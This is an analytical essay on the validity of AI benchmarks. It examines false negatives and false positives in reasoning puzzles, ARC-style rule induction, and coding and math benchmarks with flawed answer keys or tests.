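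To support the last point, Lawsen asked four models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, all in under 5,000 tokens. He gives no exact figure and says he could not afford enough trials for firm statistics. The program is a standard exercise that the models had probably seen in training, so their success is good evidence that they knew the method, but not that they could have worked it out.

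The first published version of Lawsen's argument about output limits assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would use up 64,000 tokens at about seven disks, close to where the models collapsed. After readers pointed out that models write the list only once, Lawsen put the limit at 12 or 13 disks and conceded that most models collapse well before it. He now argued that they stop early to keep their answers short, and quoted a model's output from someone else's replication: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

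According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said the comment was a joke full of errors and never meant as a genuine rebuttal. In a social media thread, Kellogg (2025) quotes a post in which Lawsen says he intended "obvious satire" and was dismayed that people took it for serious research. Kellogg adds that the joke contained real objections. Lawsen's intentions don't affect whether a puzzle has a solution, and the Apple researchers changed their paper in response to such criticism.

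### River Crossing

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) shows that the river-crossing puzzle, with N pairs and a boat that holds k people, is solvable exactly when k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. The Apple researchers had used a boat for three with six or more pairs, which makes the puzzle impossible. A model that correctly answered that there was no solution would have scored zero, the same as a model that wrote nonsense. Like scores marked against a wrong answer key, those zeros don't measure ability.

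In the latest version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues limit the river-crossing puzzles to fewer than six pairs. They point out that most models already fail at three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, and that the first mistake can come as early as the fourth crossing. An output limit cannot explain mistakes this early in such a short solution.

In a sample of its reasoning on a puzzle with just two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected a legal position because it overlooked an agent who was present. It then left the first actor with the second agent while the first agent was across the river, and declared the solution correct. Claude was therefore unreliable at checking a simple rule, so its failures on small puzzles were not false negatives.

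Other reasoning models did not necessarily share this weakness. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, with ten attempts at each. It had little trouble when the boat held two people, as in Apple's test with three pairs. It also reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs when the boat held four. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that held three.

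Solving the puzzle for 100 pairs takes little reasoning when the boat holds four people. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, and repeating this never separates an actor from his agent. The solution still takes 197 crossings, and Gemini wrote solutions of about that length without a mistake, so a long answer is not enough to make a model fail if each step is easy.

### Tower of Hanoi

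Output limits matter only for the largest versions of this puzzle. At eight disks, the answer fills about 4% of the 64,000-token limit. At 13 disks it no longer fits, so any failure from there on could be a false negative. Shojaee and colleagues have removed the results above 12 disks. Lawsen's suggestion that models choose to stop doesn't explain the failures on eight disks either. A model that stopped early would leave an incomplete list of legal moves, but the failed solutions typically contained a wrong move within the first 50.

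Some critics blamed sampling, the partly random way in which software picks each token from the model's probabilities. To test this, Shojaee and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 always write its most probable token. The model collapsed at eight disks, whereas with sampling it had solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Random choice was therefore not the main cause, at least for this model. But the result doesn't rule out the kind of accumulated inaccuracies that Raju and Netrapalli describe, because these can make a wrong token the most probable one.

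Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the output explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently at around eight disks. The length of a single answer therefore can't have been the main obstacle, but the model still had to get all 255 moves right. If it got each move right 99% of the time, it would solve the puzzle in 8% of attempts and have about a 45% chance of failing ten in a row. Ten failures are therefore compatible with a model that can apply the method but makes occasional errors.

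When two copies of the model took turns and discussed their moves, they began to struggle at four disks, which takes only 15 moves. They seldom broke the rules, but in most attempts they moved disks back and forth without finishing, so occasional slips are a poor explanation for the failure.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, saw similar loops when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 played the puzzle interactively, moving one disk at a time. The software blocked illegal moves, showed the new position after each move and kept the full history, so the models did not have to remember where the disks were. A bad move also no longer ruined the attempt, because every legal position in the Tower of Hanoi can still lead to the goal. Yet the models' performance collapsed at smaller sizes than when they wrote out the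 whole solution at once. On eight disks, when they returned to an earlier position, they made the same move as before about 40% of the time.

This is the best evidence that the failures involve more than accumulated slips, but it comes from models with reasoning switched off and from a single run of each test. A reasoning model might have noticed that it was going in circles. Su and colleagues also suggest that models may do better when they write the whole solution at once because they remember it from their training data. If so, some of the successes on small puzzles were false positives.

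The eight-disk failures show that the models couldn't reliably carry out 255 moves without tools. Concluding that they didn't know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi would be a false negative, since they could write a program that solves it.

### Checker Jumping and Blocks World

Accuracy on Checker Jumping collapsed even sooner, at four checkers of each colour. That puzzle takes 24 moves, far too few for output limits to matter. Shojaee and colleagues also report that the models did no better when the prompt contained an algorithm, and take this as evidence that the models can't follow a given procedure. But the algorithm for Checker Jumping tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends, so a model that followed it faithfully would still have to do a long search. The experiment is more convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm determines each move.

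Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models a strategy that identifies a correct move in any position and put each move in a separate request, so earlier text could not confuse the model. On the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had a fairly even error rate across moves, at most 8% on any move with up to 12 disks. On Checker Jumping, it got most moves right almost every time but failed on a few more than half the time. GPT-5.2, a newer model, showed the same pattern on larger boards.

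Most of the errors on those few moves occurred after the models had chosen a move, when they had to write out the board and miscounted long rows of identical checkers. O4-mini tended to leave out a red checker, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Counting the checkers is a task demand much like counting the letters in a word. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers to remove this demand, but they did not test the idea.

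Voting, which means asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, can separate random slips from consistent errors. It removes slips because they seldom coincide, but it can't remove an error that the model makes nearly every time. Pushkin and Abbé cite Meyerson and colleagues, who asked for one move at a time and used voting to complete a Tower of Hanoi task of a million steps without an error. On Checker Jumping, voting soon stopped helping as the puzzles grew. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers per colour, 16% with 12 and none with 13.

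Pushkin and Abbé then had the models predict eight moves ahead from several neighbouring positions and combined the predictions. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 checkers per colour, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves each. On its hardest move with 15 checkers per colour, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started from that position and every time when it started two moves earlier. A tester who took its failures on that move to mean that it couldn't make the move would therefore have reached a false negative.

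These results don't show why the models Apple tested failed with four checkers. Pushkin and Abbé tested newer models and gave them the strategy, whereas the older models had to find their own moves. The older models may have failed at finding the moves, at keeping track of the board, or at both.

Blocks World has had less attention. Lawsen objected that the prompt asked for the smallest number of moves, which is much harder to find than just any solution, while the grading program accepted any valid solution. A model that followed the instruction would have earned no credit for the extra work. The prompt printed in the latest version of the Apple paper asks only for a sequence of moves.

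The researchers' check on sampling produced a likely false negative in Blocks World. When DeepSeek-R1 always wrote its most probable token, it collapsed at four blocks. With sampling, it solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles and did not collapse completely until 30 blocks. A tester who saw only the results without sampling would have concluded that the model couldn't rearrange four blocks. The follow-up experiments covered the other three puzzles but not Blocks World, so the cause of the model's failures on larger stacks is still unknown.

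### Tools and newer models

Shojaee and colleagues did not let the models run code. They compare themselves to a teacher who already knows the answer but makes students do integration by hand to see whether they understand the method. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when products such as ChatGPT come with tools for running code. In his essay *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, he also notes that larger models have overcome many of the limits that earlier critics described. The comparison to a teacher is fair for a test of careful work by hand, but we would usually consider a person more intelligent for writing a short program instead of listing 32,767 moves.

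*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that avoids two faults of the original puzzles. Its software confirms that each problem has a solution, and drops any problem whose shortest answer would not fit within the model's output limit. For a model that can write 32,000 tokens, the puzzles stop at eight disks. These checks don't prevent errors from accumulating in answers that fit within the limit. GPT-5's accuracy across the whole benchmark fell by 16.81% without tools.

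The gap between scores with and without tools can be far larger on long tasks. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), leading models worked through circuits with many dependent steps. On the deepest circuits, they got 1% right without tools and 88% when they could run code. The models evidently understood the task well enough to program it, so as a test of understanding, most of the failures without tools were false negatives.

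Newer models still struggle with length. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on writing programs that simulate chains of events in three-dimensional scenes. Astra's score on chains of 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell much less when it worked inside Codex. However, longer chains also require more design decisions, so the decline doesn't show that Astra makes mistakes while carrying out a plan it already has.

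## Whether a right answer reached by an unintended rule counts

A long puzzle can hide a method that a model knows, while a model may solve a short one with a method that only happens to work. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for such methods by asking models to state the rule behind each answer. Many of the models' right answers to puzzles given as text came with rules that the designers had not intended. When the models received pictures, they often stated the intended rule but gave a wrong answer.

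### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

The puzzles come from ConceptARC, a benchmark that Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023. As in Chollet's ARC, the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The designers wanted the puzzles to be easy for people, and based each on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten rules with three test grids each, which makes 480 puzzles.

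Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The text version gave each grid as a table of digits from 0 to 9, with one digit for each colour, and the image version showed the coloured grids. In both versions, the models had to return a rule in words and an output grid in digits. In some runs, they could also write and run Python programs. The human results come from the 2023 study, in which people recruited online saw pictures, drew their answers and wrote down their rules. The table shows how many answers were right at the first attempt, with the models at a medium reasoning budget.

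| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73% | not tested |

With text, o3 did slightly better than people. Claude would have come close to people if the scoring had been less strict. Some of its grids were right but had extra brackets or the wrong separators, and accepting them would raise its score on text without Python from 60.2% to 72.5%.

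The researchers then sorted the stated rules into those that were intended, those that fit all the demonstrations but were not intended, and those that were wrong because they didn't fit the demonstrations.

### Four rules for one puzzle

In one puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the output is a single cell. A person wrote that the answer is the colour in the middle. O3 gave the same rule, describing the answer as the middle element of a list. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often, sort them by size and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. Gemini's rule was very similar. All four gave the right answer, so they would receive equal credit under ordinary scoring.

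A made-up row shows how the two rules can give different answers. Suppose the cells are red, grey and cyan, written as 2, 5 and 8 in the text version. Each digit occurs once, and the second smallest is 5, which is also in the middle. Swapping the first two cells gives 5, 2, 8. The middle colour is now 2, but Claude's rule still returns 5. The numerical order of the digits means nothing in the puzzle, so Claude's rule gives the right answer only by coincidence.

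In another puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to remove the two smallest, with ties decided by the lower colour number. This rule fit the demonstrations but gave a wrong answer on the test grid, so the ordinary score was enough to reveal the problem in this case.

### Right answers without the intended rule

With text and Python, about 27% of o3's right answers came with unintended or wrong rules. The share was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The researchers could not classify 19% of the rules that people gave with right answers. Excluding those for a fairer comparison raises the human figure to about 9%, still far below o3's.

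A model can also state the intended rule and get the answer wrong, so o3's score is not necessarily 27% too high. The next table compares right answers with intended rules, both as shares of all 480 puzzles. The rule figures for text are calculated from the study's published percentages.

| Model, with Python | Text: right answers | Text: intended rules | Images: right answers | Images: intended rules |
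|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

If the test is meant to measure how well a model finds the intended rule, the text score overstates that ability by 18 points for o3 and 14 for Gemini. Claude's score is about right, but only because its roughly 50 right answers without the intended rule nearly offset its roughly 60 wrong answers with it.

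The size of the answer also matters. On puzzles about counting, where the output is often a single row or column, o3 scored 80% and people 61%. On "clean up" puzzles, which require removing stray cells and copying the rest of the grid exactly, o3 scored 47% and people 89%. Copying a large grid is a task demand, but it can't fully explain o3's low score on these puzzles. About half of the models' rules that fit the "clean up" demonstrations were unintended, so the models often missed the concept as well.

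### Intended rules with wrong answers

With images and Python, 29.2% of o3's answers were right, but 40.0% of its rules were the intended ones. Without Python, 5.6% of its answers were right, but about 30% of its rules were still the intended ones. Concluding from the 5.6% that o3 could hardly ever find an abstract pattern in a picture would have been a false negative.

Beger and colleagues found signs of misread images in about half of o3's attempts with Python and 77% of Gemini's. The models got the size of the grid wrong, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. Python helped because the models could use image-processing software to read the grid. Misreading the images led to wrong answers and also made o3 less likely to find the intended rule, which it stated for 57% of the puzzles when they were given as text but only 40% when they were given as images.

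Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, tested finding a rule separately from applying it, using 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 42.5% when it used text for both steps, 45.5% when it found the rule from images and applied it to text, and 25.0% when it used images for both. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern. The large loss from applying rules in images is a firmer result than the gain from finding them in images, which is only about 12 puzzles for each model.

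One of their examples suggests that the text format itself can lead to unintended rules. GPT-4o inferred the correct rule from the pictures, which was to keep the large connected blocks of colour, but it inferred from the digits that it should select the most frequent number.

The small benefit of images may be compatible with o3's better record on text in ConceptARC. Zhang and colleagues showed the models the demonstrations again as text when the models applied the rule, so they could repair a vague or mistaken one. The full method, which also had the model check its text answer as an image, raised Gemini's score from 35.0% to 42.25% and o4-mini's from 42.25% to 46.75%.

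*Language-Guided Abstraction for Visual Reasoning* (2026) combines the formats in the other direction, adding guidance in words to a solver that works from images. It reports gains of 0.87 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.42 on ARC-AGI-2. It also raises the question of whether these gains reflect abstractions that transfer to new puzzles, but they are too small to answer it.

### How far to trust the stated rules

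Beger and colleagues assume that models accurately describe how they solved the puzzles. In over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the output grid matched the stated rule. This gives the assumption some support, but the middle-colour puzzle shows that different rules can produce the same grid, so a model might use one rule and describe another.

Sorting the rules also takes judgement. Four members of the team independently classified 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average. This level of agreement is high enough to support the large difference between o3 and people, but not small differences between models.

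The rules the models stated also varied between runs. The researchers gave each model 48 of the puzzles three times, as text and without Python. Overall accuracy was stable, but the rule fell into the same group all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. Across its four text settings, o3 found the intended rule at least once for 86% of the puzzles, so a single run may understate what it can find. At least one person found the intended rule for 476 of the 480 puzzles.

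The human data has two larger gaps. The 2023 study collected no rules for wrong answers, so nobody knows how often people found the intended rule but applied it incorrectly. No one tested people on the text version either. People given tables of digits might, like the models, notice numerical patterns and write more about rows and numbers and less about shapes.

Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing others' inference that high scores on text puzzles prove humanlike abstraction. The rules the models stated undermine that inference, regardless of how people would handle the same text. The reply is sound, but it leaves open whether models take more shortcuts than people under equal conditions. The three models also date from 2025, and the study did not test their successors on ConceptARC, although it will appear at NeurIPS in 2026, according to Mitchell's list of publications.

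### Replacing the digits with symbols

A preliminary experiment in the same study tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the original ARC puzzles. The researchers replaced each digit with a symbol, for example 0 with an exclamation mark and 1 with a question mark, and ran the model twice on each version.

| Public evaluation puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
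| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

The puzzles are otherwise identical, so a solver that treated the digits only as labels should have done equally well. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits through training on ARC puzzles, and may also use numerical shortcuts. Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code without being told it, which also suggests training on ARC puzzles.

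Symbols may also be harder for a model to handle for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Software may split them into tokens less regularly, and a model has had less training in copying long grids of punctuation. The researchers could have tested this by asking the model to copy a grid of symbols unchanged, or by keeping the digits and shuffling the colours they stand for. Shuffling would break rules based on numerical order while keeping the familiar characters. Even with symbols, GPT-5.2 solved about two-thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so most of its success there did not depend on the digits.

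### Whether the strategy has to be human

Mitchell's group objects to the unintended rules because of what the test is for, not because it considers them incorrect. Chollet designed ARC to measure a humanlike form of general intelligence, built on basic ideas such as objects, number and simple geometry. A model that ranks colour codes has not used those ideas, so its right answer is no evidence that it has them. Beger and colleagues add that models which share people's concepts will more easily explain their reasoning and work with people. They accept that unfamiliar strategies can be an advantage elsewhere, such as in finding new patterns in protein sequences.

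Millière and Rathkopf, who call one mistake about models' failures "auxiliary oversight", call a mistake about their successes "mechanistic chauvinism". This is the assumption that a model's solution can't be general if it differs substantially from the human one, even when the model does as well as people or better. In their example, a model that has learned a general procedure for adding can add, even if no person would do it that way. A model that looks up memorised sums can't answer new ones, so it can't add.

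Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities are a good starting point but should not be a requirement. If the definition of an ability includes the way humans carry it out, no experiment could show that a machine has it. This is their answer to the possible objection that people are the only sensible standard, because human thought is the only clear example of thinking with language and models learn from human writing.

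Their standard separates rules that Beger and colleagues group together, although they do not discuss ConceptARC themselves. In puzzles with overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one whose colour filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This works when the shapes on top leave large gaps in the one below, and fails when they cover very little of it. In an "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini's rule was to erase any magenta cell next to a black area that reached the edge of the grid, with no reference to a container. Reaching the edge without crossing a line is close to what "outside" means, so the rule should work for containers of many shapes.

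Whether a right answer leads to a false positive depends on what someone concludes from it. The conclusion that the model reasons as people do is false if the model used any unintended rule. But the conclusion that the model can find rules that hold in new cases is false only if the rule it used fails in new cases.

### Trying the rules on new cases

The test grid is already a new case, so the published percentages allow a rough check of whether unintended rules carry over. With text and Python, o3 got the right answer 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule and 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one that fit the demonstrations. The figures were 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. Unintended rules carried over much less often, which supports the suspicion of Mitchell's group, though more than half of o3's still worked. Puzzle difficulty may explain part of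 the gap, because models may fall back on odd rules when a puzzle is hard, and they also make more mistakes on hard puzzles.

A single test grid is a weak check. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, only two outputs looked plausible, so a rule that missed the concept would still be right about half the time. In another puzzle, Claude's rule for overlapping shapes would have passed all three test grids.

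*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) allows a stricter check, with 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts and ten test grids per puzzle. The best openly available model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten in 23.17%. It would have scored about 63% on a test with one grid per puzzle.

The drop doesn't show that the model had the wrong rule in all the remaining puzzles. A model that knows a rule but has a 10% chance of making a mistake on each grid would get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Mondorf and colleagues scored only the grids, so their results don't distinguish partial rules from careless copying. They did find signs that too few demonstrations lead to partial rules. A small model solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles when they trained it on three demonstrations per puzzle, and in 58.3%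 when they trained it on 24.

They also examined how Qwen3.5-27B represents the puzzles internally. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, tended to produce similar patterns of activity in the model, even when their layouts and rules differed. These patterns grouped more strongly by operation than by ConceptARC's own concepts. Models may thus form general categories other than the ones the designers had in mind, as Millière and Rathkopf's argument allows. Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that the model uses these patterns to solve the puzzles.

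### Five uses of one rule

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether a model that solves a puzzle can use the puzzle's rule in other ways. The name refers to "Potemkin understanding", a term for correct answers that give a false appearance of understanding. The model has to write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it, invent a pair that does, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The table shows results on 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Its last column shows how often a model would pass all five tasks if its success on each were independent of the others.

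| Model | Ordinary answer right | Program right | All five right | All five, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 56.6% | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 38.6% | 20.1% |

The researchers acknowledge that passing five tasks is harder than passing one, even for a solver who knows the rule, which could explain part of the large fall from the first column to the third. They ran most models at low reasoning effort and have no formal human scores for comparison.

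The program column is better evidence about generalisation. Each program had to give the right output for hundreds of grids, so one lucky result was not enough to pass, and nobody had to judge whether its method was humanlike. Claude was right on the ordinary test in 87.6% of cases but wrote a correct program in only 66.8%, so in at least a fifth of cases it gave a right answer without being able to write down a general rule. Most failed programs ran but produced wrong grids, so coding errors that stop a program from running explain few of the failures. Kimi had no such gap, although its ordinary score was the lowest.

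On 50 new puzzles the team made by hand, the models scored between 17% and 64% on the ordinary test and passed all five tasks only 1% to 8% of the time. Claude did best on the ordinary test but wrote a correct program in only 25% of cases. These puzzles are harder, and the team checked only that at least one colleague of each puzzle's author could solve it.

The researchers' most striking claim is that models contradict their own rules. When a model had written a correct program but made a mistake on another task, the program was consistent with the mistaken answer only 21.1% of the time. A low figure is almost guaranteed, because a program that follows the right rule can't be consistent with a wrong answer. The error rates are more informative. Counts in the paper imply that models with a correct program misjudged about 7% of the pairs they had to classify, and failed 16% of the time when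 inventing a pair and 10% when working backwards.

These mistakes may be slips by a model that had found the rule. A follow-up with GPT-5.4 fits that explanation. The researchers retested it ten times on each of 20 puzzles where it had passed all five tasks. It failed at least one new round on 15 of them, yet its programs kept passing, even on up to 10,000 further grids. For those puzzles, the model had found a general rule but applied it unreliably.

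Even a test on new cases depends on which cases someone chooses. In one ARC puzzle, every demonstration is a three-by-three grid in which the position of a grey cell sets the colour of its row. One program for generating new examples keeps that size, while another makes wider grids and divides each row into three regions. Both fit the demonstrations, but a solver has little reason to expect the wider grids. When the researchers tested the models' programs on the broader examples across the benchmark, only about 3% passed. They therefore kept to new cases that a solver could reasonably infer from the demonstrations. What is reasonable to infer is a human judgement, so even a tester who accepts any strategy relies on a human sense of which cases are alike.

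## When the answer key or the grader is wrong

Even when people agree on what a question asks, a tester needs a way to recognise a right answer. Most benchmarks have an answer key, which lists the accepted answers, or a grader, which is a program, model or person that judges each reply. If the key contains a mistake or the grader requires an irrelevant detail, a good answer counts as a failure and the slip rate rises. If the grader checks too little, a bad answer counts as a success and the guess rate rises.

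*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound test of an agent. The first is task validity, which means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. A puzzle with no solution fails this condition. The second is outcome validity, which means that a passing result shows that the agent solved the task. This condition isn't met when a question has a wrong answer key.

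### The ceiling set by wrong keys

Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong on ten of them. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90%, because it disagrees with the key on those ten. In general,

score = (1 − w)a + wm

where w is the share of questions with wrong keys, a is the model's accuracy on the other questions, and m is the share of the wrong keys that its answers match. Since a can't exceed 1, a model that scores 96% on this test must have matched at least six of the ten wrong keys. It may have learned them from a leaked copy of the test. It may also have made the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key, which is likelier when a question has an obvious trap.

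Wrong keys can also put models in the wrong order. On the same test, a model that is right on 97% of the soundly keyed questions and matches none of the wrong keys scores 87.3%. A weaker model that is right on 93% of the sound questions and matches six of the wrong keys scores 89.7%. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found a similar problem in ten standard machine-learning tests, but there the higher-capacity models agreed with the wrong labels on mislabelled items more often than simpler models did, and with the corrected labels less often. The higher-capacity models had probably learned the same labelling mistakes from their training examples. The study predates today's language models.

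People who know that an answer key has errors may also excuse too many of a model's mistakes. If a model scores 95% on a test with a few bad questions, they may blame the key for all the missing points. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguity. Leading models of the time still failed some of the cleaned questions, including elementary math word problems, and the errors in the old keys had hidden these failures.

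*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong labels to three main sources. Most often, benchmark makers assign labels by a rule instead of judging quality. RM-Bench, for example, contains pairs in which a deliberately brief reply is labelled better than a detailed one with an inserted error, but sometimes the brief reply leaves out so much that the flawed one is more useful. The second source is older benchmarks that makers reuse to build new ones. Errors from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro reappear in later tests this way, occasionally in many generated variants of the same question. The third is questions that correcting the key can't fix, because they have two identical options or an answer that depends on a convention, and so no single best answer.

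### FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath and has expert mathematicians review each problem. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours. Models may reason at length and run code, but must submit the answer as a short program that finishes within 30 seconds. They get one point for a correct answer and none otherwise, so a model that reasons soundly can get no credit if the problem is flawed.

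According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. If every error had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the old version. The real maximum score was probably higher, since a model can sometimes guess what a badly worded problem was meant to ask and give the expected answer.

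Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by a digital agency, reports that all scores rose while the ranking stayed broadly the same. If that is right, the errors had mostly produced false negatives and had affected the leading models similarly. The old scores would then have been nearly as useful for comparing models, but would have underestimated how much mathematics the models could do.

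In an earlier check, Epoch AI had a random subsample of problems reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20. The later review used AI to look for mistakes. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and people then checked the flags. The earlier subsample was random, so it is unlikely that its reviewers had simply been given the better problems. They more likely missed errors, since checking one answer can take a day. An estimate of how many keys are wrong therefore depends on how well the reviewers can solve the problems.

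### SWE-bench Verified

Programming benchmarks usually have no answer key, because many different programs can solve the same problem. SWE-bench Verified instead grades a model's code by running hidden tests on it. Each of its 500 problems comes from the history of an open-source project. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the fault was fixed, and must repair the code. One set of tests checks that the repair works, another checks that it hasn't broken anything else, and the code must pass both. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removed those they considered unfair.

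OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests cover three. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

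The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Those are the problems most likely to have tests that reject good solutions. OpenAI found about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. It didn't audit the other 362 in this study, but o3 solved them consistently, so few of them can have had tests that were impossible to pass. Even 16.4% is well above the 5 to 10% that Epoch AI had once estimated. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

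The way OpenAI chose the problems also made it unlikely to find overly lenient tests, because models pass those. Zhu and colleagues cite a separate analysis by Yu and colleagues, which found that agents could pass 5.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without a correct solution.

If all 82 flawed problems had been impossible, an honest solver could have scored at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was slightly lower, at 80.9%, but OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the audit had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the possibility that the setting had been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. A programmer working from the code before the repair could not have known that. OpenAI also found that every leading model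 it examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their original solutions.

The benchmark therefore erred in both directions, sometimes on the same problem. A model that wrote a good solution from the description alone would fail the test for "edit_only", while a model that remembered the later software could pass. Some of the 31 successes may have been lucky guesses, since programmers often choose predictable names, but the "edit_only" case shows how memory can raise a score above the highest a model could fairly earn.

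### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Software agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their labels, 249 were broken.

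These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of all the public tasks, so they can be read as rates for the benchmark, unlike the 59.4% from the earlier audit. They leave out any faults the filter missed in the other 445 tasks. The engineers and the agents also disagreed about what was wrong. The engineers judged lenient tests, which let incomplete work pass, to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

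The engineers counted about 25% of the tasks as broken, mainly in ways that could make correct solutions fail. If nobody could pass those tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 75%, but the best model scored 80.3%. Either some of the broken tasks could still be passed, because a model can happen to choose the detail that a strict test expects, or models had seen some of the solutions. OpenAI had found a few cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though fewer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified. The published counts don't show how much each explanation contributes.

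### Graders that give credit for nothing

Agents act on an environment, for example by changing a booking or editing a file, and the grader usually checks the resulting state. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks for agents and found that seven lacked task validity in some respect and seven lacked outcome validity.

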